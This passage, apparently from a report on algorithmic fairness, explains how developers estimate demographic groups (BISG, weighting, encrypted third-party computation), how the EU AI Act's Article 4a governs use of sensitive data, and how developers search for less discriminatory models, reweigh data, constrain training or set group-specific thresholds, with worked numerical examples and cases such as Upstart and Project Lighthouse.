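2. Look up the share of each group that lives in the neighbourhood, here 0.01% of all A and 0.04% of all B.
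3. Multiply the two figures for each group. Leaving out the percentage sign on the second figure, this gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for A and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 for B.
4. Divide B's product by the total. The probability of B is 0.016 / 0.022, or about 73%.

Living in a neighbourhood can be evidence that a person belongs to group B even if most residents belong to group A. Suppose the country has 5 million people in A and 1 million in B, and the neighbourhood has 500 residents in A and 400 in B. Living there is evidence for B because B makes up a much larger share of the neighbourhood than of the country.

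The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are independent within each group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States, because the census category "Asian" combines peoples who have different surnames and settled in different places. Another problem is that the method relies on address alone for people with rare surnames, because the Census Bureau publishes figures only for surnames that appear at least 100 times, as Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) note in *ℓBISG*.

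McCartan and colleagues tested BISG on a million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They assigned each voter to the most likely group, which was correct for 76% of voters when BISG used their county and 80% when it used their census block. Labeling every voter white would have been correct for about 71%, so BISG improved on that by only about 5 to 9 percentage points.

The mistakes don't cancel out. Many Black Americans share surnames with white Americans, and in Florida, Chasalow and colleagues found that sorting people into groups overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. They also tried adding up the probabilities, so that a person with a 73% chance of belonging to a group counted as 0.73 of a member. This understated the white share by only 1.4 points and the Black share by only 0.8.

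### From probabilities to a disparity

A method can estimate each group's size well and still give the wrong gap in outcomes between groups. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a lender receives 100 applications from a rich neighbourhood, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and 100 from a poor one, 30 from A and 70 from B. It approves everyone from the rich neighbourhood and nobody from the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. Assigning each applicant to their most likely group puts everyone from the rich neighbourhood in A and everyone from the poor one in B, which gives a gap of 100 points. Weighting by the probabilities instead counts each applicant from the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B, and gives the correct gap of 40 points.

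Weighting works here because the lender treats A and B applicants from the same neighbourhood alike. Suppose a second lender favours A within each neighbourhood, approving 90% of A and 70% of B in the rich one, and 40% of A and 20% of B in the poor one.

| Lender | True gap (points) | Gap from sorting | Gap from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by neighbourhood alone | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Also favours A within each neighbourhood | 40 | 58 | 23 |

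Weighting understates the second lender's gap because it assigns each neighbourhood's average approval rate to both groups, which hides the difference between the groups within a neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications with self-reported race. When they inferred race from location alone, sorting overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Requiring a probability above 90% to classify an applicant increased sorting's overstatement and left 63% of applicants unclassified.

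Sorting can also understate a gap. Black voters in the North Carolina sample were 54.6 points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats, but sorting gave a gap of 32.5 points and weighting gave 24.1. Chasalow and colleagues prove that sorting always shrinks the gap within a single place if names make no difference to the outcome once race is known. Under that condition, if 20% of the people sorted into B really belong to A, and 10% of those sorted into A really belong to B, the estimated gap is 30% smaller than the true one, so a 40-point gap is measured as 28 points. Differences between rich and poor places can push the overall estimate the other way, so a developer can't assume that sorting errs in a particular direction.

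McCartan and colleagues improve on weighting by comparing surnames within the same area. Suppose people whose surname implies a 20% chance of belonging to B have an approval rate of 70%, and an equal number whose surname implies an 80% chance have a rate of 40%. If surname matters only through race, the approval rates must be 80% for A and 30% for B, because 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 and 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40. The gap is 50 points, but weighting would estimate it at 18.

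The full method estimated the North Carolina gap at 48.5 points, much closer to the true figure. It would be less suitable for a language model that reacts to names directly, because surname itself would then affect the outcome. If a developer finds only a small gap by weighting, that doesn't prove equal treatment.

### Test panels and synthetic records

A developer can instead pay a separate panel of people to state their group and try the system. This works well for speech or face recognition, where the developer knows the right answer for each person. It works less well for measuring selection rates, because panel members may differ from actual applicants. The panel would need about 360 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 30% and 21%, and more to examine combinations such as race and sex.

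Synthetic records describe invented people whose demographic group the developer chooses, like the résumés in a paired test. They can't show how many more women than men a rule against career gaps would exclude, unless the developer already knows how career gaps differ between real men and women. Software could learn that pattern from real records, but someone would first have to collect records that state each person's sex.

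### Third parties and encrypted calculations

A developer can have another organisation hold the sensitive data and make the comparison between groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists the drawbacks of this arrangement. Enough people still have to volunteer their data, the other organisation may protect it less well, and the developer can't check the group records because it can't see them.

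Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in the United States in 2020 to measure how often guests of different perceived races succeed in booking. Perceived race is based on a guest's first name and photograph, according to Skift. Perception is the right measure here because a host who discriminates is responding to what the name and photograph suggest. Osoba and colleagues explain that the project uses an outside organisation and anonymises the data so that each record looks the same as several others.

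In the first results, hosts accepted 91.4% of bookings by guests perceived as Black, a lower rate than for white guests (Tobin, *Airbnb anti-discrimination study finds bias persists in bookings*). Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reported that success rates had since risen for every group and the disparities had narrowed, partly because of changes the company had made.

LinkedIn's newer system divides the work between two internal teams. A testing team holds estimates of members' race, made from BISG and the voluntary survey, and a product team holds the outcomes.

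1. Both teams encrypt the member identifiers, which lets them match records without learning whose they are.
2. The product team encrypts the outcomes in a way that still allows arithmetic on them.
3. The testing team multiplies each encrypted outcome by the member's probability of belonging to a group, then adds up the results.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals.

LinkedIn also changes some survey answers at random, so that nobody can be sure what a particular member said. Suppose the software keeps half the true answers and replaces each of the others with one of the remaining five categories at random. If 20% of people truly belong to a category, 18% of the resulting answers will fall in it, because half of the 20% stay there and a tenth of the other 80% are moved there. An analyst who knows the procedure can work back from 18% to 20%.

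Encryption doesn't make the estimates of race more accurate. LinkedIn weights outcomes by probability, so it can understate gaps as described above. Osoba and colleagues say they still need to calibrate BISG for LinkedIn's members.

*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) proposes a hiring system that splits each applicant's answer about their demographic group between the deployer and a third party. For example, if group B is coded as 1, the deployer might hold 7 and the third party −6. Neither number reveals the answer alone, but software can use their sum in calculations without showing it to either side. Applicants still choose whether to answer, so the results can have the same non-response bias as an ordinary survey.

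### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to permit exceptional use of this data for detecting and correcting bias. The article has been in force since July 2026 and covers two sets of organisations:

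- Developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, may process the data as far as is strictly necessary to meet the Act's requirements on bias. Those requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but developers can use the permission now to prepare.
- Deployers of high-risk systems, and developers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may process it where strictly necessary to address biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias.

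The original Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. Legislators extended it because a deployer's actions can also cause bias, and because systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that assess applications for public permits, can do harm.

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
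2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures protect it, including the replacement of names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
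6. The organisation records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

An employer that wants to check a hiring model for ethnic disparities would therefore do well to start with paired tests on invented résumés. If the model passes, the employer can still argue that it needs data on real applicants' ethnicity to find disparities that paired tests miss. The employer would not need Article 4a to compare men with women, although ordinary data protection rules would apply.

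The fourth condition makes it hard to use outside help, because sending applicants' ethnicity to an independent auditor appears to breach it. A system that gives each party only a meaningless number is easier to defend, but it is unclear from the article whether such a number counts as the data. The duty to delete the data also suits a single test better than continuous monitoring, for which a company might have to collect the data again after each correction.

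### The privacy objection

The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) criticised the proposal behind Article 4a. The Forum agrees that developers must find and correct bias, but it wanted stronger duties on them instead of easier access to sensitive data. It considers such access especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. European data protection authorities took a milder position in January 2026. According to The National Law Review, they recommended that processing sensitive data for this purpose remain strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to robust safeguards.

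Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* warns that collecting demographic data can make social categories seem natural and fixed, and can misrepresent the people in them. For instance, a test with six racial categories would miss a disparity that affects only Vietnamese applicants.

The main reply to the privacy objection is that a model can disadvantage a group through proxies whether or not anyone records who belongs to it. Without group data, the people harmed have little chance of proving the harm. This is a good reason to collect the data a test needs, but not more. A company with a million applicants could detect most of the serious disparities from a sample of several thousand and then delete the data.

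Restricting access would also reduce the misuse that worries Lucas. She told NPR that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know its employees' race and sex. Since human resources staff often take part in hiring, a separate testing team would be safer. None of this resolves the Forum's complaint about duties, because Article 4a lets many organisations use sensitive data but doesn't require them to test anything.

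### Disability and religion

Developers seldom test for disparities by disability or religion, partly because the data is hard to get. Names and addresses reveal little about disability, so BISG can't estimate it. Applicants may also keep a disability to themselves for fear of being rejected.

Even if everyone answered, there might be too few people to compare. If 1% of 5,000 applicants are blind, that is only 50 people. If a screen tended to shortlist 20% of blind applicants and 30% of everyone else, the gap would be statistically significant only about one time in three. Combining all disabilities makes the group larger but can hide a gap that affects people with only one of them. For example, a recorded interview may exclude deaf applicants without affecting blind ones.

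It is often better to recruit people with particular disabilities and watch them go through the whole application. One tester using a screen reader can discover that a form doesn't work, without a significance test. This approach also suits US disability law, which covers unjustified requirements whether they screen out one disabled person or a group.

The US census doesn't collect data on religion, so BISG lacks the figures it needs on where religious groups live. To work around such gaps, Chasalow and colleagues prompt a language model for lists of names typical of each group, then use patterns in names and places to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group. The method performed well on Lebanese voter records that state each person's religious sect.

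The same technique could help a government or employer guess people's religion cheaply, so a developer should first try paired tests that change a cue, such as volunteering at a mosque instead of a church. These tests would miss a rule in a scheduling system that rejects anyone who can't work on Saturdays. An employer can find that kind of rule by comparing the system's requirements with common religious observances, without asking applicants what they believe.

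## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. A developer that knows or can estimate which groups people belong to can look for one by comparing its model's disparity with that of other models it could have built. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that developers should do this before they release a model, instead of leaving the search to people who sue.

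"About as well" has no settled meaning in US law. In 1989 the Supreme Court required an alternative to be "equally as effective" as the employer's practice. Congress rejected that decision in 1991 and told courts to apply the law as it stood the day before the decision, although the law had been unclear then too. Some courts still require an equally effective alternative, while others accept a comparable one. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, conclude that the definition cannot be purely numerical and must rely on a standard of reasonableness. Black and colleagues require the alternative to be as accurate as the original, within a margin so small that the organisation would treat the two models as interchangeable. They use this strict definition to show that their argument holds even under it.

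### Why an alternative usually exists

Model multiplicity means that there are many models with nearly the same accuracy that treat individuals and groups differently. It arises because models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. If a model is wrong about one person in a group of ten, there are ten possible models with the same accuracy, each wrong about a different person.

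The hiring screen described earlier made 968 mistakes about 5,000 applicants. Another screen could shortlist the same number of people and make the same number of mistakes with a smaller disparity:

| | Original screen | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted from group A (qualified) | 900 (720) | 860 (688) |
| Shortlisted from group B (qualified) | 420 (336) | 460 (368) |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 704 | 704 |
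| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 264 | 264 |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The alternative selects 32 more qualified people from B and 32 fewer from A. The true positive rate was 60% for both groups under the original screen, but under the alternative it is 57% for A and 66% for B. An alternative can therefore be less discriminatory by one measure and more discriminatory by another.

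A more accurate model leaves less room to reduce disparity. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that the size of each group and its base rate restrict which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. Suppose the hiring screen were 99% accurate and so made only 50 mistakes. Even if every mistake were to shortlist an unqualified person from B, the adverse impact ratio would be 0.76, so no screen that accurate could reach 0.8 with these applicants.

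Experiments show that multiplicity occurs in practice. Coston and others, whose work Black and colleagues describe, studied a criminal risk tool and found models within 1% of its accuracy that reduced the racial disparity in selection rates by more than 10%. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) trained about four million small models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. They repeated the same training procedures many times, changing only the random choices. The gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than five.

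The 20-point range overstates what one developer could expect, because it compares the extremes of an enormous number of models. In eight of the nine combinations of dataset and standard training method, the standard deviation of the gap was only one or two points. The researchers also trained each model on part of a sample of just 3,000 people, and they expect models trained on larger datasets to vary less.

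### The argument for a duty to search

Black and colleagues make their argument about US employment, housing and credit. It can be set out as follows:

1. Models in these fields make many mistakes, so other models can be about as accurate.
2. Some of those models have a smaller disparity.
3. Ordinary development is unlikely to find them, because developers choose between candidates by their accuracy.
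4. Developers can find some of them at modest cost, since they already train and compare many candidates.
5. The law allows a practice with a disparate impact only if it is necessary, and a model isn't necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally good one with a smaller disparity.
6. So an organisation that uses a model with a disparate impact should have to show that it first made a reasonable search.

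The evidence on multiplicity supports the first two premises, although the available improvement may be small. The third is hard to dispute, because if 1,000 models are equally accurate, a developer who ignores disparity is unlikely to pick the best one for the disadvantaged group.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the search involves. Retraining a small credit model costs little, but collecting new data can be expensive. Black and colleagues would base the required effort on the cost of each method, industry best practice and the severity of the disparity. They argue more convincingly that developers should do the search than that it is cheap. To do it themselves, rejected applicants would need the model, its training data, records of how the developer built it and the expertise to use them.

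The fifth premise is the most open to legal challenge. Under the usual three-step test, the complainant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The US housing department adopted this arrangement in 2013, explaining that neither side would then have to prove a negative. Black and colleagues reply that a developer would only have to prove that it searched, which it can do with records. They also cite housing cases in which a federal appeals court required defendants to show that no such alternative was available. But when they wrote, no court had decided whether developers have a duty to search.

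In a 2019 article, Scherer, King and Mrkonich drew the opposite conclusion from multiplicity. Because nobody can be sure of finding the least discriminatory model, they proposed that a complainant should win only if the employer had "actually considered and rejected" the alternative. This would protect employers from liability for not using a model they had never heard of. But without a duty to search, it would also reward employers who never looked, since a search could only produce evidence against them.

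### Ways to search

The simplest method is to drop one input at a time. A lender whose model has 30 inputs trains 30 new models, each missing a different input, and checks how accuracy and disparity change. If the model without postcodes predicts default almost as well and has a smaller disparity, the lender can stop using postcodes.

Dropping the postcode achieves little if another input, such as the applicant's bank branch, carries the same information. Testing every combination of inputs would reveal this, but 30 inputs have more than a billion combinations, so developers can use software that narrows the search to the most promising ones.

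A developer can also keep the inputs and retrain with a new random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. These choices can determine which records the model learns from and in what order. Hays and colleagues produced most of their variation this way. The method needs no new ideas or data, but it cannot correct a bad label or a missing input.

Developers can explore a wider range of models by changing the settings or the prediction target. For example, they might vary the number of decision trees in a model, or define default as 12, 16 or 20 weeks without payment. Black and colleagues cite research on models for selecting US tax audits. When the models predicted how much income people had failed to report, instead of whether they had failed to report any, the recommended audits shifted away from lower-income and Black taxpayers. Many developers already use software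 that tries different settings and keeps the most accurate model. They could add disparity as a tiebreaker with very little extra effort.

Joint optimisation makes disparity part of the training goal. For example, the software could minimise the error rate plus one-tenth of the gap in selection rates. A model with 19.4% errors and a 9-point gap would score 20.3, and a model with 19.6% errors and a 5-point gap would score 20.1, so the software would choose the second. A larger weight on the gap would allow a greater loss of accuracy for the same reduction in the gap.

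Joint optimisation usually requires data on people's groups during training, and some lawyers regard this use of the data as disparate treatment. The other methods need the data only to test finished models. Black and colleagues recommend joint optimisation where appropriate, but warn that developers who rely on it alone will overlook better labels and inputs. In tests by Hays and colleagues, the disparity still varied between models trained with a limit on it, so developers can combine joint optimisation with retraining.

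### When to stop

A search could go on forever, because another attempt might always produce a better model. Critics of the proposed duty have complained that nobody has set a limit. Hays and colleagues' answer is to continue only while the next model is worth its cost. If b is the value of reducing the gap by one percentage point and c is the cost of training one more model, the search ends when

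b × (expected reduction from one more model) ≤ c

Suppose a lender spends $500 to train and check another model, and values each percentage-point reduction in disparity at $10,000. The lender should stop searching when it expects another model to reduce the disparity by 0.05 points or less.

The expected reduction in disparity from training another model is the chance that it beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. If a lender trains t + 1 models independently by the same procedure, each is equally likely to be the best, so the last one is the best with probability 1/(t + 1). After nine models, the tenth has a 10% chance of beating them all. If the average improvement would be half a point, the expected reduction is 0.05 points and the lender can stop.

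This probability is an average over all possible searches. A developer whose first nine models were unusually poor would have a better chance with the tenth, but wouldn't know it. Hays and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the chance of improvement. In at least 95% of searches, the true chance stays below this limit from start to finish, so the developer can check after every model and stop at any point. From the second model onwards, the limit is

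1 − [20(t − 1) + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

| Models trained so far | Average chance that the next is better | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 44% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The calculation also needs an upper limit on the size of the improvement. Without further assumptions, this limit is the whole remaining gap. If the lender's best model has a 5-point gap, the lender would need to train nearly 1,000 models to meet the 0.05-point target with this guarantee. At $500 each, those models would cost ten times what the lender thinks removing the entire gap is worth. A developer who assumes that better models are at least as rare as worse ones can halve the limit, but the guarantee is still practical only when retraining is cheap, as it was for Hays and colleagues, whose models cost about $0.00004 each.

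In all nine combinations of dataset and standard method, the expected gain fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models. In several, it was tiny after fewer than ten. The stopping rule typically let the search run for tens of models longer than necessary, and even longer on the mortgage data.

Sixty attempts are not enough for every search. Black and colleagues mention a company that tests lenders' models. It found no suitable alternative in 100 attempts but found some in 300. The guarantee applies only to repeating one random procedure on the same data. It doesn't cover new data or inputs that the procedure could not have chosen, or a search in which earlier results guide later attempts. A developer who reaches the stopping point may therefore do better to try a different label than to give up.

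The rule also lets the firm decide how much a smaller disparity is worth, so a firm that sets a low value can stop searching almost immediately. Hays and colleagues point out that a court could estimate the value the firm implicitly used from when it stopped, and then ask whether that value was reasonable.

### Gains that disappear on new data

A model can look less discriminatory because of who happened to be in the test data. Suppose a developer tests 100 models that all have a true gap of 9 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest measured gap would be about 4 points, even though that model is no better than the others. The effect is usually smaller when developers test all the models on the same people, because the measurements then share some of the error.

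Developers can check whether a reduction in disparity is real by setting aside some data before the search and using it only to test the chosen model. If the gap between groups is 4 points in the search data and 8 in the set-aside data, most of the apparent gain was luck. Black and colleagues recommend testing disparity as rigorously as accuracy and repeating the search whenever the developer retrains the model.

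Hays and colleagues' guarantee accounts for measurement error only by assuming that test results overstate the best model's performance at least as much later in the search as they did earlier. The guarantee should fail in no more than 5% of searches. In tests with standard training methods, it never failed on the mortgage data but failed in 16% to 38% of searches on the employment data. The researchers attribute the failures to the artificial way they simulated the searches and expect the assumption to hold in real ones. They may be right, but until someone shows this, a developer should check the chosen model on new data before relying on the guarantee.

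### Upstart and the price of accuracy

Lenders also object to giving up any accuracy, because a small drop can be expensive. For a lender with $1 billion in loans, losing an extra 0.1% to defaults costs $1 million. But developers can rarely predict a model's performance precisely enough to be sure of such a small difference. This was the central issue in the independent monitoring of Upstart, a US company whose lending model uses information about borrowers' education as well as their finances.

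Civil rights groups had raised concerns that Upstart's model might discriminate by race. In December 2020, Upstart and two advocacy organisations agreed to appoint a law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor. According to Black and colleagues, who draw on the monitor's public reports, the firm found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. Upstart replied that the model met a valid business need by predicting which borrowers would default or repay early.

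The monitor then tried every combination of the model's inputs and a range of settings. To decide which alternatives performed well enough, it estimated the uncertainty in the original model's performance. Upstart tested its models by splitting the data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until it had tested on every part. From the results, the monitor calculated a 95% range of 20 points either side of the model's average error score and a 68% range of 10 points either side. It reasoned that an alternative within the range would probably serve Upstart's purposes as well as the original.

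Several alternatives qualified. One was within the narrower range and significantly reduced the disparities in approval rates for both Black and Hispanic applicants. Another reduced them further but was within only the wider range. The monitor also refused to recommend any model that created a new disparity for another protected group.

Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The two sides never agreed on how to judge whether an alternative performed well enough. The search took almost two years, and Upstart had replaced the original model by the time the monitor published its results. Black and colleagues consider this delay evidence that firms should search for alternatives during development. Two of them had advised one of the advocacy organisations during the monitoring, so they were not neutral, but the delay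 is clear from the dates of the reports.

The monitor's test has a weakness that supports Upstart's position. Suppose the original model's error scores on the five parts are 1,000, 1,010, 980, 1,012 and 1,018, and an alternative model scores 5 points higher on each. The alternative is well within the 20-point range, but it is consistently worse. A firm could reasonably reject it if those 5 points cost a lot of money.

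If the lost accuracy would cost the firm very little, consistency alone is a poor reason to keep the larger disparity. The firm should therefore estimate the cost of a given loss of accuracy and set a tolerance before it sees the alternatives. Black and colleagues would also require firms to justify their measure of performance, because a firm that can appeal to any effect on revenue can reject almost any alternative.

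### How US lenders search

Lenders have had to deal with these questions for decades, as the 2026 interviews by Black and colleagues show. The researchers recruited their 35 participants through their own contacts and referrals, and interviewed no one from smaller lenders or state regulators. Participants may also have described their firms' practices too favourably. The interviews therefore show which practices exist, but not how common they are across the industry or how much they reduce disparities.

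Lenders usually begin by rating each model's risk. Models that approve or price loans get the most thorough tests because they directly affect customers. Staff then check whether each input has an understandable connection to creditworthiness and how strongly it correlates with a protected attribute. Some firms sort inputs into a green list that modellers may use, a yellow list that needs more analysis and a red list that modellers may not use.

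Most participants who described how they search for an alternative to a model with a disparate impact said their main method was to drop one input at a time. Several thought this no longer worked for complex models. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and, among those that performed within 1% to 2% of the original, chose the one with the smallest disparity. One lawyer's firm often skipped disparity tests for models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it didn't know what it would change if it found a disparity.

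Many firms separate the people who build models from those who test them for discrimination. Only the testers can see demographic data, which prevents a builder from putting race into a model. But at some firms the builders can't see the test results either. One engineer said builders were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another firm gives its builders a tool that estimates disparity without revealing anyone's group, but limits how often they can use it. The firm fears that running it 150 times would indirectly use demographic data. The limit also prevents the kind of long search that Hays and colleagues study.

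Even when the testers find an alternative, business executives decide whether to use it or keep the original model and accept the legal risk. Some firms allow no loss of performance, and one participant had heard modellers argue that a difference of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy score was meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet refuse to accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

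Participants said their firms did this work mainly because of government supervision. US financial regulators can examine a lender's models without waiting for a complaint, whereas the EEOC mostly responds to complaints from individuals. One lawyer worried more about examinations than lawsuits because examinations happened all the time. The threat of an examination led firms to search for alternatives and keep records, but it also encouraged some to focus on looking diligent. Although the law also covers other attributes, firms mostly tested for disparities by race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

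The federal consumer finance regulator has since removed disparate impact from its main credit rule. If participants were right about what motivated their firms, many lenders now have much less reason to search.

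## Changing the data, the training or the decision rule

If a search turns up no suitable alternative, a developer can change the training data, the goal of the training or the rule that turns scores into decisions, specifically to reduce a disparity. Correcting a wrong label should come first, because a model trained on the wrong outcome will still predict it after any other change. An employer that buys a finished model can usually change only the decision rule.

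### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing makes some training records count more than others, so that group and label are unrelated in the data from which the model learns. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record the weight

W = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that does have it. In the hiring example, 40% of applicants belong to group B and 35.2% of all applicants are qualified, so qualified members of B would make up 14.1% of the records if group and qualification were unrelated. They make up 11.2%, so each of their records gets a weight of 1.26.

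| | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 1,200 | 0.88 | 1,056 |
| A, unqualified | 1,800 | 1.08 | 1,944 |
| B, qualified | 560 | 1.26 | 704 |
| B, unqualified | 1,440 | 0.90 | 1,296 |

The weighted base rate is 35.2% in both groups (1,056 of 3,000 in A and 704 of 2,000 in B). During training, a mistake about a qualified member of B counts 1.26 times as much as it would without weights, and a mistake about a qualified member of A counts 0.88 times as much. The developer needs to know people's groups to calculate the weights, but the finished model doesn't use group membership. Kamiran and Calders wanted to leave it out of the model because a company may have to answer legally for decisions that depend on it.

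Reweighing can remove the influence of a pure proxy. In the earlier example, managers hired 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and an applicant's district predicted hiring only because it revealed the applicant's group. In the reweighed data, the hiring rate is 45% for both groups in both districts, so district no longer predicts hiring. An input that also predicts the outcome within each group keeps some of its influence, and selection rates can still differ between groups.

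Reweighing assumes that the model should not learn the difference in base rates. This is reasonable if biased assessors caused the difference. But if 40% of A and 28% of B really are qualified, the weights make the model underrate applicants from A and overrate those from B. Reweighing also can't identify which labels are wrong. If the assessors overlooked 240 capable people in B, all 240 are still labelled unqualified, and the model may learn to reject people who resemble them.

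Kamiran and Calders tested several methods on US census records, using models that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. An ordinary model's selection rates for men and women differed by 16.5 percentage points, and removing sex from the data left the gap at 16.7. A variant of reweighing that duplicates or deletes records near the decision boundary reduced the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86% to 84%.

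### Adding a constraint to the training

A developer can also leave the data alone and limit the disparity during training. The problem is then to find the model that will

minimise the error rate, subject to |selection rate of A − selection rate of B| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. The limit could equally apply to the gap in true positive rates. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, describe this approach as committing to a nondiscriminatory algorithm and then choosing the most accurate one. The commitment can reflect the designer's own preferences or an outside requirement such as a law.

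Joint optimisation, described in the previous section, uses a penalty instead of a limit. Adding a third model to the earlier example shows how the two are related:

| | Error rate | Gap (points) | Error plus 0.1 × gap | Error plus 0.3 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 19.4% | 9 | 20.3 | 22.1 |
| Model 2 | 19.6% | 5 | 20.1 | 21.1 |
| Model 3 | 20.4% | 1 | 20.5 | 20.7 |

If the limit is 2 points, only Model 3 qualifies. The software chooses Model 2 at a penalty weight of 0.1 and Model 3 at a weight of 0.3. The choice changes at 0.2 because moving from Model 2 to Model 3 adds 0.8 points of error and narrows the gap by 4 points.

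Software can't list every possible model, so it can look for a suitable penalty by trial:

1. Train a model with no penalty and measure the gap.
2. If the gap is above the limit, increase the penalty weight and train again.
3. If the gap is well below the limit, reduce the weight to recover some accuracy.
4. Stop when the gap is just within the limit.

Selection rates are awkward to train on because they don't change until someone's score crosses the threshold. Many programs therefore limit the gap between the groups' average scores, which changes smoothly. A model can meet that limit and still select the groups at different rates, so the developer also has to check the final decisions.

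### Separate thresholds for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 60, and each group of applicants includes 1,000 people who would repay.

| Threshold | A's repayers approved | B's repayers approved |
|---|---|---|
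| 70 | 600 | 450 |
| 60 | 750 | 600 |
| 50 | 900 | 750 |

The true positive rate is 75% for A and 60% for B. To make the rates equal, the lender can do the following:

1. Calculate each group's true positive rate at every threshold.
2. Find pairs of thresholds that give both groups the same rate. Thresholds of 70 for A and 60 for B give 60%, while 60 for A and 50 for B give 75%.
3. Estimate the profit from each pair and choose the most profitable.

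If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $4,000, raising A's threshold to 70 costs the lender $30,000, because it turns away 150 people who would repay and 30 who would default. Lowering B's threshold to 50 costs $90,000, because it brings in 150 people who would repay and 60 who would default. The cheaper way to achieve equality is therefore to refuse more good applicants from A, which does nothing for B. If the thresholds could be set more finely, the lender would usually both raise A's and lower B's, because the people closest to the original threshold cost least to reclassify.

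If the lender raises A's threshold to 70, it refuses an applicant from A who scores 65 and approves one from B with the same score. The lender must therefore know each applicant's group when it decides, which is why the method's legality is disputed. Reweighing and constrained training can avoid this by using group membership only during training.

Hardt and colleagues applied their method to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people when the same threshold applied to everyone.

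| Rule | Share of the maximum possible profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equal true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Equalising both error rates costs more because the scores predict default less accurately for minority groups. The lender has to give up its better information about white applicants, and decide some cases at random, until its decisions about them are as inaccurate as those about the group it predicts worst. The dollar cost to a real lender could be quite different, because the study counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than default on one new loan.

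"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" argues that requiring equal true positive rates gives companies an incentive to collect better data, because a company bears the cost when its score predicts poorly for one group and better data can reduce that cost. Even so, the paper recommends adjusting thresholds only when a developer can no longer improve the inputs and data.

### What the changes cost and whether they last

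When base rates differ, requiring equal selection rates makes even a perfect model less accurate. A perfect hiring screen would shortlist 1,200 people from A and 560 from B. Equalising the rates with the same number of places would mean replacing 144 qualified people from A with 144 unqualified people from B. Those 288 mistakes would lower accuracy to 94.2%, and Kamiran and Calders prove that no way of doing this makes fewer. Requiring equal true positive rates wouldn't lower a perfect screen's accuracy, because its true positive rates are already equal.

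Evidence from real models favours changing the decision rule, at least where a developer is allowed to use the protected attribute in that rule. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compared more than 11,000 trained models on 11 tasks. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model after training could match the best available combination of accuracy and equal error rates.

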